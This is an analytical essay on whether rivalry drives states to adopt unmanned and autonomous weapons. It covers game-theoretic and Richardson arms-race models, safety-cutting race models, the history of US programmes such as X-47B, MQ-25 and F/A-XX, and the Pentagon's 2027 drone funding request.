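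FPV drones fall into this middle ground. A pilot in a trench can use one to stop an advancing tank, or to kill the soldiers in the next trench before an assault. Long-range one-way attack drones look more offensive, but a state that expects an invasion might want them to hit the invader's airfields and fuel depots. Software makes drones even harder for a rival to judge. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for every attack can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and an update could remove the need for approval overnight. A rival that can't check has good reason to assume the drone can attack without approval.

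Whether drones favour the attacker is a separate question, and Jervis considered an earlier version of it. After the 1973 war, analysts thought that missiles costing $20,000 might have made half-million-dollar tanks a bad buy. If so, peaceful states could have defended themselves cheaply and stayed out of arms races. Further study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis left the matter open. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) find the balance between attack and defence just as unsettled for weapons that use AI. But they point out that cheap drones and sensors have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive in Ukraine, which would ease the security dilemma on land.

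*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive weapons, whatever its motives. Buying them therefore does little to prove that a state is peaceful, and one that is peaceful has to make large concessions before others believe that it is.

### Two states, two choices

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons or hold back. The table shows the payoffs for one state, and the other has the same payoffs.

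| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State deploys** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the state gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying. Deploying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives the state a better result whatever the rival does. In this game, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, both states reason the same way and end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

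Officials sometimes reason this way in writing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the outcome worth 3 in the table above.

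The payoff for deploying alone could fall from 4 to 2 if the rival can copy the weapons within a year or two, or if the weapons turn out to be unreliable. A state that expects its rival to hold back would then prefer to hold back too, because the payoff is 3 if both hold back and only 2 if it deploys alone. A state that expects its rival to deploy would still prefer to deploy.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back pays 3*p* on average. Deploying pays 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore at least as good when

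3p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2

Restraint becomes rational if each side thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead. Both states may still deploy out of mistrust, but anything that builds trust now helps. It would not have helped in the original game, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would have deployed anyway.

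How much the states must trust each other depends heavily on the prize for moving alone. If that prize is 2.5, each state must see a two-thirds chance that the other will hold back, and if it is 3, each must be certain of it.

The payoff for holding back alone matters too, and Jervis thought fear of this outcome drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A country that can survive falling behind can wait and see. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. In the Stag Hunt above, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 cuts the required chance that the rival also holds back from a half to a third. Cheap drones may well raise this payoff, because a country that falls behind can field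 them quickly, as the Americans did with LUCAS, and catch up. An autonomous fighter takes years to develop, so falling behind would be more frightening.

Rivals also face this choice repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each state holds back until the other deploys, and then deploys permanently. A state that deploys first gets 4 for one year and 1 every year after that, instead of 3 every year. It doesn't gain by deploying first if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. Most governments could meet that condition, but only if they can quickly detect a rival's deployment.

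Recent papers disagree about which game the states are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, treats the choice between limiting and accelerating autonomous strike drones as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and adopting safe practices as a Stag Hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is mainly about a race to build superintelligent AI, argues that arms races often resemble Stag Hunts because weapons use up money a state could spend on something better. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that if each player always does better by defecting but all would prefer joint restraint, joint defection is the only stable outcome of a single round. He notes that Jervis's Stag Hunt doesn't meet the first condition.

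Dasdan's theorem is correct, but it takes the payoffs as given. How much the United States or China would gain by deploying alone is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how long the lead would last. Krepinevich's history of military revolutions suggests a few years. Brose predicts that the militaries that adapt will dominate the others, which implies a much larger gain.

### Richardson's equations

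States don't make this choice once and for all. They add weapons year by year and watch each other as they go. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist better known for his work on weather forecasting, began writing equations for this process while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of weapons, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = kx − ay + g

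The constants can differ between the two sides, but starting with equal ones is simpler. For unmanned weapons, *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's drones. The constant *a* measures how much a state's own stock slows further arming, mainly through maintenance costs and opposition from people who would rather spend the money elsewhere. The constant *g* covers everything that pushes a state to arm regardless of how many weapons either side has. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, used *g* for feelings about treaties, and it can be negative if relations are good. A territorial dispute would raise *g*, as would a wish to keep soldiers out of danger.

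If each side has *x* weapons, and *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, each stock grows at a rate of 0.5*x* − *x* + 1, or 1 − 0.5*x*. Growth stops when each side has 2 weapons. If *k* rises to 1.2, the rate becomes 1 + 0.2*x*, which is always positive, so the stocks grow without limit. If time is measured in years and both sides start with no weapons, each has about 32 after a decade, and the growth rate approaches 22 percent a year.

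A competition can be expensive and still level off. At *k* = 0.9, stocks settle at 10 each instead of 2. One calmer state can also be enough to stabilize a race. If one side has a *k* of 1.2 and the other 0.5, their stocks settle at 5.5 and 3.75, because stability depends on the product of their *k* values. Goodwill can also stop a race if stocks are still low. If *g* is −1 and both sides have a *k* of 1.2, equal stocks below 5 shrink, while those above 5 grow without limit.

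Richardson called this way of treating nations a "caricature". He described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", as Smith (2020) recalls in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Mathematicians are still refining the equations. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds time lags and a non-linear term for the psychological side of a conflict.

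The evidence for the equations is rather weak. Richardson fitted them to military spending before the First World War, which did grow exponentially, but that was one case, and in 1951 he counted only three great arms races in all. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find limited evidence of a stable reaction between two countries' military budgets. India and Pakistan seemed to show one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time they became nuclear powers. The equations are most useful for clarifying what "pressure" would have to mean, because unless *k* is well above zero, a state is buying weapons for reasons other than its rival's arsenal.

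### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Rivalry may also affect how carefully a state tests what it builds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this effect among teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They suggest the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

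Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. To overtake the leader, the other team must set its safety 0.3 lower than the leader's. At full enmity it gets nothing if it loses, so it will keep undercutting the leader until it has no safety left to give up. The leader is secure only when its safety has fallen to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the trailing team stops undercutting sooner, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. A narrower lead raises both risks.

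The model's most surprising result concerns information. For two teams and a µ of 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But between the less hostile teams, the risk falls from 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when it also knows its rival's, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to neglect safety.

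The model probably fits weapons less well than it fits a race for a single prize, because an arms competition has no finishing line and its leaders rarely win everything. A disaster in the model also harms everyone equally, whereas a faulty drone is likely to hurt the force that uses it, which gives an army a selfish reason to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more bleakly, that rivals cut safety to the lowest workable level, but it gets this result by measuring a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety has no value of its own in that formula, so a state would cut it even if the multiple were zero, and the formula can't show how much of the damage comes from rivalry.

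Armed forces sometimes skip tests. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the case to show how a rush to field AI could go wrong. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so although the case is good evidence that militaries cut corners under pressure, it does little to show that rivals cause that pressure.

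According to Lawfare, Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" when he ordered the military to adopt it more widely. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what people want from an AI and what it does. His order doesn't prove that anyone has dropped a test, but officials who have to choose between meeting a deadline and running trials for another month now know that the secretary prefers meeting the deadline.

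### Is this an arms race?

Scharre shares the worry about safety but rejects the term "arms race." He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, which may reach 20 or 25.

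Scharre argued that military AI was nowhere close to that standard. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. In a later interview, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", according to Rodriguez. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the related point that the companies involved mostly seek profits and market share and don't build weapons.

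Scharre's argument is more convincing for AI than for unmanned weapons, because drones are weapons and anyone with access to the factories could count them. His spending figure shows AI's share of the budget in one year, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can double every year without making much difference to the total. Most people would also call it a race of some sort if two states, purely out of fear of each other, each moved a tenth of their budgets from crewed aircraft to drones. Wallace's test would not count this, because neither state's total spending would rise. Kempkey and colleagues find that spending on autonomous systems is rising in several states, but they leave open whether this is an arms race or ordinary modernisation.

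Scharre prefers to call this a security dilemma. In his main example, Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals let machines make decisions, and the machines decide faster than people but worse. Each side might give machines more control to keep pace, although both would rather not. Scharre compares this to the "arms races" of biology, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains an advantage. He also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's warning that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem if the rival's response leaves both sides worse off.

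Scharre wanted officials to stop talking about an arms race because such talk encourages other countries to skip tests. In the Stag Hunt, a government that announces a race makes its rival think it is less likely to hold back. If the rival puts the chance of restraint below one half, the rival should deploy.

### Reasons to buy drones without a rival

A government may want unmanned weapons regardless of what other countries do, because voters dislike casualties, companies want contracts, and their factories bring jobs. An air force or a navy may buy drones to protect its share of the budget, and a president may want them because important countries have them. Some of these interests also work against drones, as Brose warned.

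In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald (2025) give the fullest account of why the United States bought some kinds of unmanned weapon and neglected others, and why aircraft now dominate an arsenal that once consisted mostly of munitions. Their evidence includes military writings and interviews with senior officials, and their history runs from mines and balloons to Reapers and Global Hawks. They attribute these choices to several causes, including each armed service's culture, beliefs that took hold after the Vietnam War, shocks such as the September 11 attacks, and persistent individuals such as Andrew Marshall of the Office of Net Assessment. Rhodes, reviewing the book for the Australian Army, also stresses that an American weapon needs more than technical readiness to win funding.

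In another review of the book, Coventry (2026) explains that two beliefs were especially important. One was that the public would not tolerate losses, so the military should take Americans off the battlefield. The other was that military technology advances in sudden leaps and the first to move wins. This second belief concerns rivals, but it spread through offices and war games in Washington and could drive purchases even when no rival was close. The theory of military revolutions may therefore have helped to produce the build-up that people now cite as evidence for it.

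Domestic concerns about losing pilots, and the demand for aircraft that could watch a road for hours, explain purchases of the Reaper better than competition with another state does. In Afghanistan, it was used against insurgents who had no air force and no comparable drones. Rivalry is a more plausible explanation for CCAs, because the Air Force wants them for fighting an enemy with modern jets.

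### Telling the causes apart

Total spending can't show whether two states are reacting to each other. Smith points out that arms can grow exponentially because two states react to each other, because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. Richardson's equations can produce the same buildup with or without rivalry. In the earlier stable example, both sides have a *k* of 0.5, an *a* of 1 and a *g* of 1. Two states that ignore each other could instead have a *k* of 0, an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 1. If all four states start with the same stock of arms, their stocks follow the same path and level off at 2.

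A state that reacts to its rival looks the same as one that buys for domestic reasons until something changes on one side. If the rival scrapped its whole arsenal and kept it at zero, the first state would drop from 2 to 1, while the second would stay at 2. Researchers can't run that experiment, but they can look for smaller versions of it. If rivalry drives purchases, a state should buy faster after its rival fields something new and slower after the rival cancels a programme. If domestic causes drive them, orders should follow elections, casualties, factory closures and fights over service budgets. Domestic causes would also be more likely if two services faced the same enemy but bought very different amounts.

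Comparing countries that have a serious rival with those that don't is another way to test how much rivalry matters. If countries with no dangerous neighbour buy drones almost as eagerly as those facing Russia or China, rivalry explains only a small part of the shift. Michael Carl Haas, writing in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that states may adopt autonomous weapons to gain an edge, out of fear that others will do so first, or because the weapons have proved superior in battle. The war in Ukraine has given every army battlefield evidence at once, so many countries may buy drones at the same time without reacting to one another. Kempkey and colleagues concede that much of today's investment may have little to do with any particular demonstration in a smaller war.

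A state's attitude to limits is probably the most revealing evidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would welcome a treaty that reliably stopped both from deploying, since it would raise their payoffs from 1 to 3. But if a government valued unmanned weapons for sparing its own soldiers, so that mutual deployment was worth 3.5 instead of 1, it would refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. The two kinds of government look the same to an outsider, because both deploy and both mention their rivals when they ask for money. Their private planning papers, or their reactions to a serious offer of inspections, would show the difference.

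Dasdan's example of competitive pressure is the Russia–Ukraine war, in which both countries rapidly expanded their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. That fits an action–reaction process, but two armies already at war would want more of any weapon that worked, whether or not the enemy had it, so the war can't separate these causes well. Peacetime purchases by the United States and China would be a better test, especially if historians could one day match the dates of each side's decisions with what each government knew about the other.

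## Why did earlier plans to replace crews stall?

The United States first set targets for replacing crews 25 years ago, when no other country could match its armed forces. In section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal for a third of the military's "deep strike" aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015.

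These targets were narrower than they sound. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and the B-2, the stealth aircraft that would attack first in a war, plus at least 30 drones able to get through working air defences. The ground target applied only to vehicles the Army would buy through its Future Combat System, a planned family of networked vehicles and robots. Drones also had to be reusable, so cruise missiles and one-way attack drones didn't count. Section 220 calls the aircraft target a goal and sets no penalty for missing it, although the Military.com post *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) describes it as a mandate.

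The armed forces missed both targets. In 2000 the Air Force had a little over 50 F-117s and 21 B-2s, so it would have needed about three dozen drones for them to make up a third of the fleet. After it retired the F-117 in 2008, ten would have been enough, but in 2010 it had no combat drones of this kind in service. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the Future Combat System's ground vehicles in 2009, before the Army had fielded any, so the fleet that Congress had defined did not exist in 2015. The Army's tanks and infantry carriers all needed crews, and its robots were mostly small machines for finding and disposing of bombs.

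### From strike drone to tanker

The Navy kept trying the longest. It began work with DARPA on a combat drone for aircraft carriers in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). The Air Force had a similar project, and in section 220 Congress asked the Navy to plan for an aircraft that shared as much as possible with the Air Force's. The Pentagon merged the two efforts in 2003. AFCEA, a military electronics association, described the aim as field-testing a drone by the end of the decade for missions too dangerous for pilots.

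The early tests went fairly well. Boeing's X-45A dropped a guided bomb on a test range in 2004. But in 2006 the Pentagon cancelled the joint Air Force and Navy programme. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, an effort that eventually led to the crewed B-21. The Navy continued with Northrop Grumman's X-47 to test whether an uncrewed jet could operate from a carrier.

Landing a drone on a carrier was difficult. Air Force drones can use runways more than two miles long, whereas a carrier's landing area is a few hundred feet long and moves with the sea. The aircraft has to catch a steel cable with a hook, and if it misses it must take off again at once. The unmanned X-47B was launched by catapult from the USS *George H.W. Bush* on 14 May 2013. In July it landed on the same ship twice in one day, then detected a fault in a navigation computer during its third approach and diverted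 to an airfield ashore. It flew from a second carrier that November, and in April 2015 it became the first unmanned aircraft to be refueled in flight.

By then the Navy was planning an operational successor, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). Officials and members of Congress disagreed over whether surveillance or strike mattered more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2015) that the disagreement had delayed the programme, and that an aircraft designed mainly for strike could be harder and more expensive to build. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted more ambitious strike goals. Representative Randy Forbes, chairman of the House seapower subcommittee, told Breaking Defense that the drone needed more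 range and a better chance of getting through air defences like China's. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus defended the more modest design.

In early 2016 the Pentagon settled the argument by choosing a tanker. The Navy had planned to spend more than $3 billion developing UCLASS through fiscal 2022, according to GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016). Its new budget request cut UCLASS funding from $434.7 million to zero and asked for $89 million to start work on the tanker, Military & Aerospace Electronics (2016) reported. Congress, however, had supported a strike aircraft and allocated $350 million for it, according to ExecutiveGov.

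The tanker drone was attractive because carriers were short of fighters, and some of their F/A-18 Super Hornets were spending their flights refuelling others. It would return those fighters to combat and extend the range of the rest, so the Navy would be using an unmanned aircraft to get more out of its crewed ones.

The tanker, now called the MQ-25 Stingray, has been slow and expensive to develop. Boeing won the contract in 2018 and was supposed to fly the first development aircraft in 2021, but did not do so until April 2026. The Navy first expected the MQ-25 to be ready for service in 2024, then 2026, then 2027, and now expects it to be ready in February 2029, according to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026). The Pentagon blames production problems, changes to the production schedule and a labour strike. Aviation Week reported that in November 2026 Boeing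 and the Navy were still preparing to send an MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time, more than thirteen years after the X-47B landed on one.

The Pentagon now estimates that the MQ-25 programme will cost $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or $255.8 million each. Nine of the aircraft are for testing and development. GAO's estimate, which excludes military construction, is $218 million each. Neither figure is comparable with the $92 million price of an F-35A, which excludes development. GAO found that the Navy had lacked data on Boeing's actual costs under the fixed-price development contract, so the Navy can't yet give a good figure for building an MQ-25. In September 2026 the Navy signed a $562 million contract for the first three production aircraft and some parts for the next three, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). Although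 the MQ-25 carries no crew, estimates of its running costs have also risen, partly because the Pentagon revised its manpower figures.

### The drones that did succeed

While the combat drones struggled, the Predator and the larger Reaper succeeded. The Predator began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft, and the Air Force fitted it with missiles in 2001. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan badly wanted its long surveillance flights. The Predator didn't need stealth, speed or much autonomy, because the Taliban had no radar-guided missiles to shoot it down.

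Drones such as the Predator and Reaper mostly added a new kind of mission, video surveillance, while fighters still dropped bombs and protected other aircraft. Demand for video was so high that the Air Force also bought a crewed surveillance aircraft, the MC-12 Liberty. The service's testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee on the fiscal 2011 budget listed the MC-12 alongside Predators and Reapers as investments in the same work. Drones did displace some fighters. In 2010 the Air Force retired about 250 older ones early and moved some of the people to drone units and other priorities, but it kept most of its fighters and continued to buy F-35s.

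Work and Brimley traced the limits of these machines to the "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs that planners ordered them for, which rarely included fighting an enemy with good air defences. Reapers have since faced such an enemy in the war with Iran, and they make up more than half of the 81 American aircraft that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists as lost or damaged.

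### Technology, rivals, pilots, Congress and cost

Immature technology is a good explanation for the failure of plans for unmanned ground vehicles. In March 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got a little over seven miles before it became stuck. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, but they followed a marked route and were not under fire. A combat vehicle also has to cope with ditches, rubble, other vehicles and people. The Army's goal of having a third of a new fleet do this by 2015 was very ambitious.

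Technical limits are a weaker explanation for aircraft, because the X-47B had done what sceptics expected to be hardest. But it never had to find a moving target, survive a missile or work with its navigation signals jammed, and the Navy never had to keep dozens of the aircraft running at sea for months. The MQ-25's delays suggest that turning a successful test aircraft into a dependable product takes far longer than the test itself, even for the relatively simple job of carrying fuel.

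The lack of a strong rival also mattered, though it held back expensive crewed weapons as well. In 2009 Gates recommended cuts to several programmes meant for conventional war, including the crewed F-22 fighter and the Future Combat System. Stealthy strike drones and stealthy fighters are both luxuries against an enemy with no air force. But in two cases, planning for a strong opponent did not lead to removing the pilot from the main strike aircraft. Forbes was already pointing to China by 2015, and the Pentagon still picked the tanker. The Air Force also had a capable enemy in mind when it gave up the joint drone for a long-range bomber, and that bomber has a crew.

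Critics of pilots' influence would expect that result. Pilots have long held most of the top jobs in the Air Force, and combat drones threaten the work that got them there. In 2008 Gates complained that getting the service to send more surveillance aircraft to the wars was "like pulling teeth". The Air Force at first insisted on trained pilots for its Predators, while the Army let enlisted soldiers fly a close relative of the same aircraft. Since both services were fighting the same enemies, this difference is better evidence that culture slowed the adoption of drones than complaints about pilots' attitudes are.

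The Navy's case is less clear. It planned to put UCLASS under the command that ran the E-2 Hawkeye, a crewed radar plane, according to a USNI News report that New Gathering Storm (2015) reposted. Fighter pilots may have welcomed that choice, but it also made sense to assign a surveillance drone to the surveillance community. Naval officers who doubted that a drone could replace a strike fighter might have been right about the drones available then. Culture probably did more to slow the spread of working drones than to stop those still in development.

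Congress promoted unmanned weapons but also protected existing crewed aircraft. It wrote the one-third goals, and fifteen years later some of its most powerful members were asking for a more ambitious strike drone than the Navy wanted. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense* records that in 2009 the House and Senate Armed Services Committees both voted to continue building F-22s despite a veto threat. A 2020 House draft would have restricted funding to retire the E-8, a crewed aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground. Such measures make crewed aircraft harder to retire and leave less money for new systems, but they don't explain why the Pentagon turned down a strike drone that Congress was willing to fund.

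Cost growth gave officials a reason to cancel programmes, but it doesn't explain why they cancelled some and spared others. They cancelled the Army's Future Combat System after its estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion. The F-35 also went far over its original budget, but the Pentagon kept buying it because three services and many allies were counting on it to replace their old jets. No squadron was counting on the Navy's UCLASS drone in the same way, so when money ran short the Navy could easily drop it and keep flying Super Hornets.

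The evidence suggests that the Army could not have met the target for unmanned ground vehicles whatever it did, but that the Pentagon could have built a strike drone. Such a drone would have been difficult and expensive to develop, but so were the crewed aircraft that the Pentagon bought. The Navy had limited money and no urgent need for a drone that could survive over China, so it chose one that helped its existing fighters.

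### "The last manned strike fighter"

In April 2015, Mabus had predicted that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy ordered. Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015) reported that he meant bombing missions, and that dogfighting would still need pilots. He went further in May, saying that the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, "should be unmanned", according to a report on the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2016).

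Part of his argument was that the Navy would be "bypassed" if it did not lead in unmanned aircraft, because "we're not the only ones working on this", as Alert 5 quoted him. He also created a Navy staff office for unmanned weapons and a senior civilian post to oversee them. But Breaking Defense pointed out that the decision on the next fighter would come long after he left office.

On 29 September 2026, the Navy gave Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion to develop the F/A-XX. *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026) calls it a strike fighter and says it will help "the world's best aviators" to "come home safe". It will eventually replace the Super Hornet and fly alongside CCAs. The Pentagon had earlier tried to freeze the programme, according to *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract* (Trevithick, 2026). The contract pays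 for test aircraft, so a later government could still cancel the F/A-XX before the Navy buys any for its squadrons, but for now Mabus's forecast looks wrong.

The Air Force had already ordered a crewed fighter, Boeing's F-47, in March 2025. That order counts against the wider idea that the F-35 would be the last crewed fighter, though not against Mabus's forecast, which covered only the Navy. The two new fighters also seem to be distinct designs. Felstead (2026), in *Why was the US Navy's F/A-XX programme awarded to Boeing?*, notes that the Navy's picture of the F/A-XX appears to lack the small forward wings shown in the first image of the F-47.

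### What a capable rival should change

If competition drives replacement, replacement should speed up when a capable rival appears. The United States had no such rival when it set the one-third goals, and it now plans around China. To confirm the theory, the share of money and combat missions going to crewed aircraft would have to fall. Buying more drones would not be enough, because the Air Force bought hundreds of Predators and Reapers without such a rival and kept most of its fighters. Fear of China has helped to produce two new crewed fighters, the F-47 and the F/A-XX, which is early evidence against the theory.

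The Cold War is also a difficult case for the theory. In the 1960s the United States sent hundreds of reconnaissance drones against Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese air defences to avoid risking pilots, as Fontanellaz recounts. The theory predicts this, but the Air Force disbanded its drone units in the 1970s, while the Soviet Union was still a formidable opponent. A strong rival may be necessary for replacement but not sufficient, especially if the drones are unreliable and the service has other priorities.

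A faster pace today could also have two causes, better technology and rivalry with China, because software has improved enormously over the same years that China has grown stronger. The kinds of missions in which drones spread fastest should help show which cause matters more. If it is technology, drones should take over refuelling, patrols and cargo flights at least as fast as combat. They should spread fastest in the missions that a war with China would make most dangerous for pilots, which Predators and Reapers never took over, if the main cause is rivalry.

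## What are states buying now, and is it replacing crewed forces?

An unmanned system replaces a crewed one if a service buys fewer crewed systems because of it. It accompanies a crewed system if the two fight together and the service keeps buying both. It adds something new if it does a job no crew did before, as the Predator drone did when it watched a road for a whole day. Governments can spend a great deal on systems that accompany crews or do new jobs, but only replacement supports the forecast that crews will disappear.

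### From Replicator to DAWG

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of unmanned systems cheap enough to lose in combat within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Two years later the armed forces had received hundreds of the systems. Members of Congress complained about the slow progress, and Replicator had neither a permanent office nor steady funding, according to Defense One (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

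DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the office a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and gives them immediate feedback, while the armed services run many of the programmes.

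The growth is less dramatic than those two figures suggest. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* gives more comparable figures. For 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. For 2027 it sought more than $70 billion for the two together, a bit over four times as much.

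Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said the Pentagon planned to spread most of DAWG's request over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. That comes to a little under $11 billion a year. Harrison thought the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion now and "not really change their plan at all".

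Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the request, which the Pentagon also calls its Drone Dominance initiative:

| Purpose | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (getting machines to work together) | 4.5 |
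| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems, and nearly as much would go on stopping other countries' drones.

### What Congress has granted

The Pentagon put only $1 billion of DAWG's money in its regular budget and left the other $53.6 billion to a separate reconciliation bill, which the majority party can pass in the Senate without minority votes. Hurst said reconciliation money suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology because officials have more freedom over when to commit it. But the $350 billion bill needed votes from almost every Republican in a closely divided House, a few months before an election.

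Leading Republican senators already had doubts about the bill by June. On 12 June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was asked what would happen if it failed. He said the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning the most advanced and expensive ones. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would have to decide how many of these to give up for cheap autonomous ones. Michael also conceded that it would have to buy fewer drones and move more slowly.

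In September DAWG's director said he did not know whether the money would come (Breaking Defense, *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time for it (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

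The regular spending bills offer DAWG much less than the Pentagon requested. Insinna (2026) reports in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that House appropriators proposed $1 billion in June. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG, but it is unclear whether this is on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon had put in its regular budget. Even $4 billion would be about 7 percent of the request, though if Harrison is right that the request would be spent over five years, it would be roughly a third of what DAWG had expected to spend in one year.

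Neither bill is law. On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap that holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, and stopgaps usually don't allow new programmes to start (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). On 8 December the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of another stopgap and two full-year bills, neither of them for defence. Congress has therefore not yet granted any of the increase.

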